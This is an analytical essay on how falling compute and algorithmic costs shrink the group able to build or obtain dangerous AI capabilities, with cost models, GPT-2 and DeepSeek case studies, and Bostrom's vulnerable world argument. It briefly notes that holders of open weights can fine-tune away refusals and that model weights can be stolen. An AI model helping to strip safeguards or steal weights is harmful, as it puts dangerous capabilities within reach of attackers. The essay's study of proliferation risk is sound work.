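# How the smallest group able to build a dangerous AI capability has changed over time

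## What counts as the smallest group able to build something

The first organisation to reach a new capability in artificial intelligence (AI) usually spends a great deal on it, and later ones reach the same level for less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. A similar fall in cost matters much more for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to design a pathogen, because it determines whether they are available only to a handful of large companies, to any university laboratory, or to one person working alone.

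The *minimum group* for a capability is a combination of people, money, computing power and time that is just enough to obtain it. There is usually more than one such combination, because more of one resource can make up for less of another. A rich group, for example, can buy more chips and finish sooner.

Such a combination is meaningful only when three other things are fixed: the capability level (a set standard of performance, such as a test score or a completed task), the date, and the route (whether the group trains a model itself, copies one or pays to use one). The minimum group can then be written as *M*(*c*, *t*, *r*), a function of capability, time and route. A claim that it has shrunk should compare two dates with *c* and *r* held fixed, but many loose claims don't. For example, "A student can now do what once took a company" often compares a company that trained a model with a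 student who rents one.

AI companies seldom describe the groups they fear this exactly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" in the published safety policies of twelve developers, mostly without definitions. Magic came closest to a full specification, describing a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Zhang's own scheme grades actors on six attributes. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, time from under a day to over six months, and organisation from a lone actor or small cluster to an institution of a hundred or more. The other three, which can distinguish ten programmers from ten virologists, are skill with AI, prior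 knowledge of the harmful field, and access to equipment. The tiers are too coarse to track a trend, because a fall in cost from $900,000 to $60,000 would not change an actor's tier.

Know-how is the hardest ingredient to measure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that the techniques behind AI progress are found in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, and can leak through a casual chat or a conference talk. One engineer who changes employer can therefore lower the minimum the new employer needs, even if chip prices stay the same.

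### Training, running and releasing a model

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers using data. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, and *training compute* is the total for the whole run. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at about 10<sup>20</sup>, a hundred thousand times less. Specialised biological tools like AlphaFold could contribute to weapons development, so a model trained with little compute is not necessarily harmless.

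*Inference* means running a model after it has been trained. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, so one expensive training run can serve millions of people. Developers now let models use extra compute on intermediate steps before they answer, which improves performance on hard problems. The capability of a given set of weights therefore depends partly on how much compute its user will pay for per question.

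What outsiders can do with a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options. The most restricted models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Customers can use others through an app, or through an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. *Open-weight* models are more open still, because anyone can download, run and modify their weights. Most of these are not open source in the usual sense, because the developer withholds the training code and the data.

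Open release is irreversible because the weights are a file that people can copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but they cannot remove copies on private drives. The developer of a closed model can repair a flaw for everyone at once, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. After an open release it can do none of these things, and a motivated user can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. An accidental release has the same effect. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Once the weights are out, the cheap route they provide remains available whatever the developer or a government later decides, so the minimum group does not grow back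 to its earlier size.

### Five routes to one capability

A group that wants text of the quality GPT-4 produced in 2023 has five ways to get it, listed here roughly from most to least expensive, with prices from the period.

1. Train a model from scratch. The group gathers the data, hires the engineers and pays for the entire run. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with a security researcher, gives an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4, with staff and infrastructure on top.
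2. Adapt an existing model. The group takes weights that someone else trained and trains them a little further on chosen examples, a step known as fine-tuning. This has no standard price. A starting model already close to GPT-4 needs little work, while a weak one may need most of a full training run.
3. Distil one. The group collects a stronger model's outputs and trains a model of its own to imitate them. An early example, DistilBERT, took 3% of the computing behind the original, according to the research institute Epoch AI. At that ratio a near-copy of GPT-4 would cost about $2.3 million, though the ratio comes from a far smaller model and may not carry over.
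4. Download or steal one. The training bill disappears. The group still needs machines to run the model, at usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write.
5. Rent access. The group needs an account and a means of payment, and the provider owns the machines. At the same running cost a million tokens, several novels' worth of text, comes to less than $5 plus the provider's margin.

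The order can change, most obviously for theft, because the smallest group able to steal a model's weights depends on how well the weights are protected. RAND sorts would-be thieves into five classes, from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second class, in Zhang's summary, includes a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. If a company's defences stop everyone below the fifth class, theft may take more people and money than distillation would.

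The first and last prices differ by a factor of more than ten million for the same quality of text, which is why building a capability and using it have to be considered separately. Only the first route creates a new capability; the other four depend on somebody having already paid to create it. On the day a capability first appears, the smallest group able to build it may be a company with hundreds of millions of dollars, while the smallest group able to use it is one customer, if the company sells access.

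A group that holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards and work unobserved, while a group that rents access is subject to the provider's rules and can lose that access suddenly. Carrying out a harmful act may also require a laboratory, restricted materials or people with hands-on experience, which no form of access to the model provides.

### Why the frontier gets dearer while everything behind it gets cheaper

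Matching the performance of an existing AI model has become cheaper, while training a model at the *frontier*, the most capable models in existence at a given date, has become more expensive. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic announced the same performance for a tenth of that. GPT-4, in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3.

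The same improvements drive both movements. Computing power per dollar for AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms and data also reduce the training compute that a given capability requires. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, or software progress when it includes better data. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz distinguish two effects of these improvements. The *access effect* is that a fixed capability level costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys more capability each year, which helps the largest spenders as much as anyone.

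Leading developers have used improvements in technique to build stronger models rather than to rebuild last year's models for less money, and they have raised their budgets as well. Technique determines the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, but the cost of a frontier model depends on how much the richest developers are willing to spend. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a poor guide to the cost of matching a model from three years earlier.

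### When a capability counts as dangerous

A capability is dangerous if it enables serious harm given the defences available at the time. A model that finds flaws in software is a grave threat if attackers get it before anyone has repaired the flaws, but a smaller one if defenders have already run a better model over the same code. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The danger a model adds also depends on what people could already do. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies make possible.

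GPT-2 is an awkward case for any such definition. OpenAI announced this language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in passable prose better than any earlier system. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abuse on social media, and mass-produce spam and phishing. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published only a much smaller version.

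The decision split opinion. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that the choice was justified because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right but criticised how OpenAI handled it, saying that hinting at dangers without backing them up has its own risks.

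OpenAI was, in effect, estimating the smallest group that could reproduce GPT-2. It conceded that some researchers could do so, but hoped to limit how many would and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and a small group had turned out to be enough. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that students were among those who succeeded. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish, while a team at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The cost of rebuilding GPT-2 has since fallen much further.

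OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. But readers in a survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where the people who talked about misuse showed little technical skill, but they said that states and sophisticated criminals were much harder to observe.

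GPT-2's weights are still on the internet, unchanged, but it is hard to think of anyone they could help to do harm today, because a spammer or propagandist can download or rent a far better model. Perhaps GPT-2 was never dangerous. Nine months of monitoring forums is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. The weights are harmless now in the sense that they add little to what people can do with stronger models, which doesn't mean society has learned to cope with synthetic text. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, so the 2019 worry about cheap, fluent fakery came true with other models.

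GPT-2 also shows how much the answer depends on holding the capability level fixed. In 2019 a few students could build GPT-2, which its developer had considered too risky to publish. The models that cause comparable alarm in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the meaning of "dangerous" changes over time, the smallest group able to build a dangerous model appears to have grown enormously, even though the cost of building GPT-2 itself collapsed over the same years.

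## What economic models predict about who can build what

Researchers have used simple equations to model how a capability spreads from the group that pioneered it to groups with less money. The equations treat spending on training compute as the main difference between groups, so they mostly describe groups that train a model from scratch.

Pilz and colleagues built their version in two steps. Money buys arithmetic: an investment of *i* dollars gives a compute budget *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), where *f*<sub>h</sub> depends on the price and speed of chips. Arithmetic then buys performance: *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), where *f*<sub>a</sub> depends on how good the training algorithms are. Joining the two gives

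*p* = *f*<sub>c</sub>(*i*) = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)),

and Pilz and colleagues call *f*<sub>c</sub> *compute efficiency*. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a test score. They assume that a model gains a given capability once its performance passes some level.

*f*<sub>c</sub> is a curve on a graph with money on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The curve moves up and to the left each year because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The leftward shift is the access effect and the upward shift is the performance effect.

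If a dangerous capability X needs more performance than anyone can yet afford, the large investors who spend heavily to push the frontier will reach it first as efficiency improves. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, will reach it next, followed by individuals and academic groups. By then the large investors may have found a further dangerous capability, Y. This order follows from the actors' budgets alone. The model does not predict dates, because Pilz and colleagues drew its curves for illustration and made no claim about their slopes.

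The basic model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that groups use only models they trained themselves, none of which is quite true. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. Leaders also keep more of their techniques secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends widen the leaders' advantage. Published or stolen weights narrow it by giving small groups the capability without any wait. Some specialised biological models need so little compute that a small laboratory might even develop a dangerous capability before the leaders do.

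### A rich group and a poor one

Putting dates on this order requires a rate. The simplest assumption is that the minimum cost of a capability falls by the same factor every year:

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> · *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

Here *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost when the capability first appears, *t* is the years since then, and *g* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much arithmetic each year, and better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed by a factor of 2.8 each year, then *g* is 1.4 × 2.8, or about 3.9. A group with a budget *B* can afford the capability after ln(*C*<sub>0</sub>/*B*) / ln *g* years.

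Suppose a capability costs $100 million at first and *g* is 4. A company spends $100 million on training every year, and a small team spends $100,000. The last two columns of the table show what the training each can afford would have cost in year 0.

| Year | Cost of the original capability | Small team's training, at year-0 prices | Company's training, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100,000 | $100 million |
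| 1 | $25 million | $400,000 | $400 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $6.4 million | $6.4 billion |
| 4 | $390,000 | $26 million | $26 billion |
| 5 | $98,000 | $102 million | $102 billion |

In year five, the small team can train a model that only the company could train at the start. By then, the company can train a model that would have cost $102 billion at the start. It still gets a thousand times as much training as the team. If the company had also doubled its budget every year, it would get 32,000 times as much.

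The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the groups' wealth. At *g* = 4, a group with a tenth of the money can build the same capability only about 1.7 years later.

The formula covers only computing costs. Training a large model also takes skilled engineers, whose salaries don't fall by a factor of four each year. If the project in the example also needed $1 million of staff time, its total cost would fall from $101 million to about $1.1 million in five years, then barely fall further. At that point, cheaper chips would barely help the small team, because its problem would be finding people who can do the work.

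### Why modest models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that costs fall but doubt that the leader's advantage lasts. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. Their argument rests on diminishing returns. *Loss* measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. If a developer divides its compute well between model size and data, loss is roughly

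*L*(*C*) = 1070 · *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7,

where *C* is now training compute in FLOP (not cost). No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Ten times as much compute takes about 30% off the rest, and the next tenfold increase takes 30% off a smaller remainder.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000. The poor developer's spending stays at that level, while the rich developer's grows by a factor of 3.57 a year. For both, better chips multiply effective compute by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Both developers' losses approach 1.7, so the gap in loss must eventually shrink toward zero. It first widens for a little over three years and peaks at about 0.20, when the rich developer is spending 70 times as much as the poor one. After ten years the rich developer is spending about 336,000 times as much, and the gap is down to 0.09.

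The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 in place of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

Loss has little practical meaning in itself, so Gundlach and colleagues also converted it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The gap between the rich developer's score and the other developer's starts small, grows large, and shrinks again as both models approach the maximum score. The rich developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

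Economic models predict that convergence will come much faster for people who only run AI models than for those who train them. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the compute to train.

Their evidence is mixed. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly narrowed the gap with the best available models. But a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train, so its price is weak evidence of who can build one. For training, they had only model size, a rough proxy for compute. By that measure the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

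### What the disagreement turns on

The predictions depend mainly on whether the performance people want from an AI model has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues assume that extra performance usually stays valuable, but they allow for exceptions such as reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, which cannot fall below a certain level.

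*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the point precise, and its team included all three researchers who made the meek models argument. The paper considers two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. It proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek, under mild conditions, only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. That is a demanding test, since raising compute from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP moves log log *C* only from 4.05 to 4.09.

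The same skill can look weak on one measure and strong on another. Suppose a job has many independent steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of finishing a 693-step job. The more accurate model can do jobs ten times as long, although the difference in accuracy is less than one percentage point and must shrink as both models approach 100%.

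Fogelson and colleagues applied this to software tasks, graded by how long they take a person. In their stylised projection, a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer start out equal in 2023. With the projection's constants, the frontier model's success rate on one-hour tasks is 13 percentage points higher at the start of 2030, but only one point higher by 2035. Over the same five years, the length of task that the frontier model can complete with a 50% success rate grows from 38 times to more than 500 times that of the fixed-budget model.

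Some dangerous capabilities look like fixed thresholds. A model either can or can't guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and once it can, further improvement adds less to the danger. Other capabilities, such as adapting to a defender who is fighting back, may have no ceiling. Both arguments imply that poor groups will eventually reach a fixed threshold. They differ on what capabilities the leaders will have by then, which matters a great deal if leaders are meant to defend everyone else.

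Settling this question would take several years of results from developers with known, fixed training budgets, compared with frontier results on the same tasks and measured in units that track real usefulness or harm. Such data would be hard to collect because leading companies now seldom disclose their training compute. Fogelson and colleagues also want to know how revenue grows with compute, since customers who keep paying more for the best model evidently still benefit from improvements.

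Overall rankings are a poor substitute for measures of specific capabilities. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes between developers becoming similar in overall performance and becoming similar in what they are good at. For example, two models can have the same average score even if only one of them is good at virology.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

A dangerous capability, however cheap, does harm only if somebody uses it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagined that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered how to make a bomb from glass,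 metal and a battery.

Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. Other physicists would have worked it out, and he could not have warned them without revealing it. Governments could have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries, but extortionists, nihilists and people curious about the result would have destroyed many cities first.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if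 they suffered badly for it. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The group size at which civilisation is in danger depends on how much damage the group can do. Bostrom compares two worlds in which five semi-skilled people can build a weapon with a year's work. In the first, the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive. In the second, it is a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, and civilisation would probably last only a few years.

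Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier made a similar point half in jest. His "Moore's Law for Mad Science", quoted in *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. At that rate, the minimum would fall from 160 to 145 in 22.5 years. On the usual scale, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160 and one in 740 has an IQ above 145, so 43 times as many people would qualify. The rate is invented, and a high IQ doesn't provide materials such as plutonium. But the calculation shows how a slow, steady fall in the minimum can greatly increase the number of people who meet it.

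### Whether more capable groups means more harm

The expected number of successful attacks is roughly *N* × *q* × *s*, where *N* is the number of groups able to attack, *q* is the share that try, and *s* is the share of attempts that get past the defences. If a billion people could each build a city-destroying bomb and one in ten million tried, there would be a hundred attempts. If only a thousand groups could build one and the same share tried, the chance of even one attempt would be about one in ten thousand.

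The share would not be the same, though, because people who want a weapon go looking for it. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. A fall in cost may add much more risk by bringing a capability within reach of a single determined cult than by bringing it within reach of a thousand more university laboratories. Reducing the minimum group size from five people to one also removes the need to recruit accomplices, any of whom might go to the police.

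The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to Bostrom's paper before it was formally published. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance as a remedy.

Defences could hold *s* down as *N* rises. By the time a small group reaches X, the large investors should have stronger models to defend with. If performance has hit a ceiling, the investors lose that advantage in quality but can still run many more copies, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a harder case, in which very many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before anyone can build a safe version. Defenders would then have no stronger system they could trust.

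### The numbers these arguments lack

Predicting a date from any of these arguments requires a measured value of *g*, and there may be no single value to measure. Fogelson and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic advances save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a rate estimated from frontier models overstates how fast a poor group's costs fall. A smooth curve also doesn't account for the sudden drop in the cost of obtaining the capability when a company publishes its model's weights.

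Estimating risk from cost requires more numbers. *N* depends on how many groups have each amount of money and skill, but Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of actor without estimating how many there are of each. The best guide to *q* is a short list of cults and terrorist organisations. Defenders also need to know how their own speed compares with *g*. In the example of the company and the small team, the team waits ten years if *g* is 2, five if it is 4 and three if it is 10. A defence that takes seven years to build would therefore be ready three years early if *g* is 2 and four years late if it is 10.

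## Rebuilding the same model with fewer people and less money

Since 2019, people have repeatedly rebuilt GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first considered too risky to publish in full, and several have recorded what they spent. Their records give the cleanest measurement of *g*, the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year. The target has stayed nearly the same, while the price of the computing needed to reach it has fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to about $40.

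### Seven years of GPT-2

OpenAI trained the full model for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, which are processors designed for AI. Google charged $8 an hour for each device, so the computing cost about $43,000 (32 × 168 × $8), according to *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took the details from a Reddit thread and a model card, not from OpenAI's accounts, and the sum covers only the run that succeeded.

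Two master's students with no earlier experience of language modelling, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, led the Brown University rebuild later in 2019. They started from the published code of a similar model called Grover, changed few of its settings, and collected training text by following links that Reddit users had voted for, as OpenAI had done. They tried several times to get missing details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing at about $50,000, slightly more than OpenAI's own run. The expertise required had fallen within a few months, although the price had not. Google donated the computing, so the students did not have to pay for it.

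Even so, a rebuild could go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Addendum*, a programmer who had attempted one alone admitted making several beginner's mistakes, such as letting test data mix with training data, and missing some details of what OpenAI had done.

Karpathy's own rebuilds account for most of the later fall. Since October 2025 he has used nanochat for them, a small program he published for training a chatbot from scratch.

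| Date | Builder | Machines and time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | 32 TPU v3 devices, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| Later in 2019 | Two students at Brown | Donated cloud computing | $50,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy | 8 H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | 8 H100 chips, 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy | 8 H100 chips, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | Karpathy, with AI agents | 8 H100 chips, 1.80 hours | $43 |

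The H100 is a chip that Nvidia designed for AI, and the last three prices assume that a machine with eight of them rents for $24 an hour. The October figure comes from the programmer Willison (2025), and the March one from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a public list of the fastest runs. The software company Apidog gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40. When the record was 2.02 hours, Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, put the price of a run at $48 normally and about $15 on spare machines, which a cloud provider can take back at any moment.

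The fall from $43,000 to $73 is about 600-fold. Spread evenly over seven years, that makes *g* = 600<sup>1/7</sup>, or about 2.5, so each year's price is 40% of the previous year's. With the March result, the fall is a thousandfold and *g* is about 2.7. Both values of *g* are well below the 4 in the earlier example of a company and a small team. If *g* were 2.5, the small team would wait seven and a half years instead of five. If the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4 fell at the same rate, it would reach $100,000 in a little over seven years.

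The cost fell faster after 2024. It dropped 64-fold in the five years to 2024 and then another ninefold in less than two years. Better techniques explain some of this, but so does greater interest in cutting the cost, because the lowest recorded cost falls only when someone tries to beat it. A cheap rebuild might have been possible in 2022 without anyone attempting it.

Nanochat's models match GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They are built differently, so these runs don't reproduce GPT-2 itself.

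GPT-2 scored 0.2565. Karpathy ran one record-setting recipe seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven were below GPT-2's score, and the average was slightly above it. A group following the recipe could therefore expect a model about as good as GPT-2. Karpathy compares talking to a model of that quality to talking to a kindergartener.

### Where the savings came from

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* splits the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024 into three factors. Hardware became about 10 times cheaper for the same peak speed. Karpathy's 2024 run needed about a third as many arithmetic operations, mainly because it used better text and didn't go over the same text repeatedly. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to software that kept the chips busier.

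The hardware factor is probably too high. Gundlach uses a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which is the peak Nvidia quotes for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. Ordinary training at the same precision can reach at most half that speed. Correcting for this cuts the hardware factor to between 5 and 6 and doubles the remainder.

The same method works for the whole 600-fold fall, because Karpathy published the operation count for the January 2026 run:

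- **Fewer operations: about 21-fold.** GPT-2 took roughly 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, if OpenAI went over its text ten times. Nanochat took 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>.
- **Cheaper hardware: about 6-fold.** This compares peak speed per dollar of rent, using the corrected figure for the H100.
- **Busier chips: about 4.5-fold.** OpenAI's run would have used about 11% of its processors' peak speed, and nanochat used about 50%.

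OpenAI never said how many passes it made over the training text, and estimates range from 10 to 100. With 20 passes, the number of operations fell about 42-fold and the gain from keeping chips busier was only about twofold. The product of the two depends little on the number of passes assumed. Hardware contributed a factor of about 6, and software, algorithms and data together contributed nearly 100. If a government had frozen chip prices in 2019, it would have prevented only a small part of the fall in cost.

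Separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms is harder, but nanochat's records isolate a few changes. Switching to ClimbMix, a free text collection published by Nvidia, cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried several other collections without any gain. Moving much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, saved only about 4%, so switching to a free dataset saved more time than several weeks of engineering did.

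In a second competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, most of the speedup depended on research that others had paid for and published. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on web text. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 36 contributors and 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques they took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted contributed 3.0, and techniques they invented contributed 1.6.

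The latest record shows the risk of relying on a single target. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, or about four cents' worth of computing. The program builds a table of which words tend to follow which phrases in a large body of text, and gives the model the likeliest continuations as hints. It predicts famous passages from *Moby-Dick* almost perfectly, although most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases. The model reaches the required loss, but it may not be able to do everything else the smallest GPT-2 could. Nanochat's 22 tests are a safer basis for estimating the price of rebuilding a model.

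### Skilled labour and the cost of discovery

When Karpathy announced the 2024 rebuild, the Reddit user StartledWatermelon objected that he had not counted the cost of his own time. The commenter argued that the talent behind GPT-2 had cost at least ten times as much as the computing, and that the price of talent had not fallen as much. Karpathy had also reproduced a model without repeating the experiments that led to it. furrypony2718, who had started the discussion, replied that the figures measure what a technology eventually costs, not what it costs to develop first.

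The labour can cost far more than the computing. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth $2,400. At that rate, cutting the record from 204 seconds in early 2025 to 86 seconds in March 2026 took about $200,000 of labour and saved about 80 cents in computing per run.

But the contributors published their code, so the next person pays none of the $200,000. One person can now obtain a model like GPT-2 by renting a machine and running a script. Without the script, the job would require someone with Karpathy's skill, and without the published research behind it, something closer to OpenAI's original team. Publication removes the fixed labour cost that would otherwise stop the minimum from falling.

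Small groups may struggle without other people's discoveries. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, distinguishes improvements that help models of any size from those that help only at large scale. Josephson's team combined three improvements that work at any size in a model of 165 million parameters and matched the original's performance with about 3.5 times less computing. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduces the computing needed by 10 to 50 times at large scale, but by much less in small models. A group that could afford to test it only in a small model could reasonably conclude that it made little difference.

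The evidence for this is thin, since Josephson's team experimented on one small model and relied on published papers for the rest. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, is also a good counterexample. It first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun, on a task that cost a few dollars a run, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in models thousands of times larger. Cheap experiments can therefore produce discoveries that matter for frontier models, though a group can't count on making one.

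### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, tests the same objection on a much larger model. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable model with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million chip-hours on full H100s, eleven times as many.

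DeepSeek's technical report estimates that the training run cost $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. Many people took this for the cost of developing the model, although the report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The other costs were much larger. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would cost $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, at a cost of over a billion dollars, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this. The technical report credits about 200 people. If 150 of them earned $100,000 for a year's work, their pay would total $15 million, nearly three times the cost of the training run.

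The cost of the experiments is the hardest to estimate, and they are probably also the hardest part to skip. According to Josephson, the DeepSeek innovations that mattered most work best at large scale, so the company had to test them on large models. A newcomer with $5.6 million who didn't already know the training method would have run out of money long before the final training run.

So the objection holds for the first group to build such a model, but it is weaker for later groups, because DeepSeek described its methods in detail and a competent team could rent the chips instead of buying them. $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what that team would pay for one successful run, not counting salaries and failed attempts. Few groups would bother to rebuild the model, since DeepSeek also published the weights.

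### Counting the people

Papers and technical reports list the people who worked on a model, which gives a rough measure of team size. The earliest model in the table, AlexNet, classified photographs. Its success in a 2012 competition persuaded many researchers to take up the methods behind current AI.

| Model | Year | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | Authors of the paper |
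| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 | Authors of the paper |
| GPT-2 rebuild at Brown | 2019 | 4 | Authors, two of them students who led the work |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | Authors of the paper |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 | Contributors, including safety and deployment staff |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 200 | Contributors, including data annotators and business staff |
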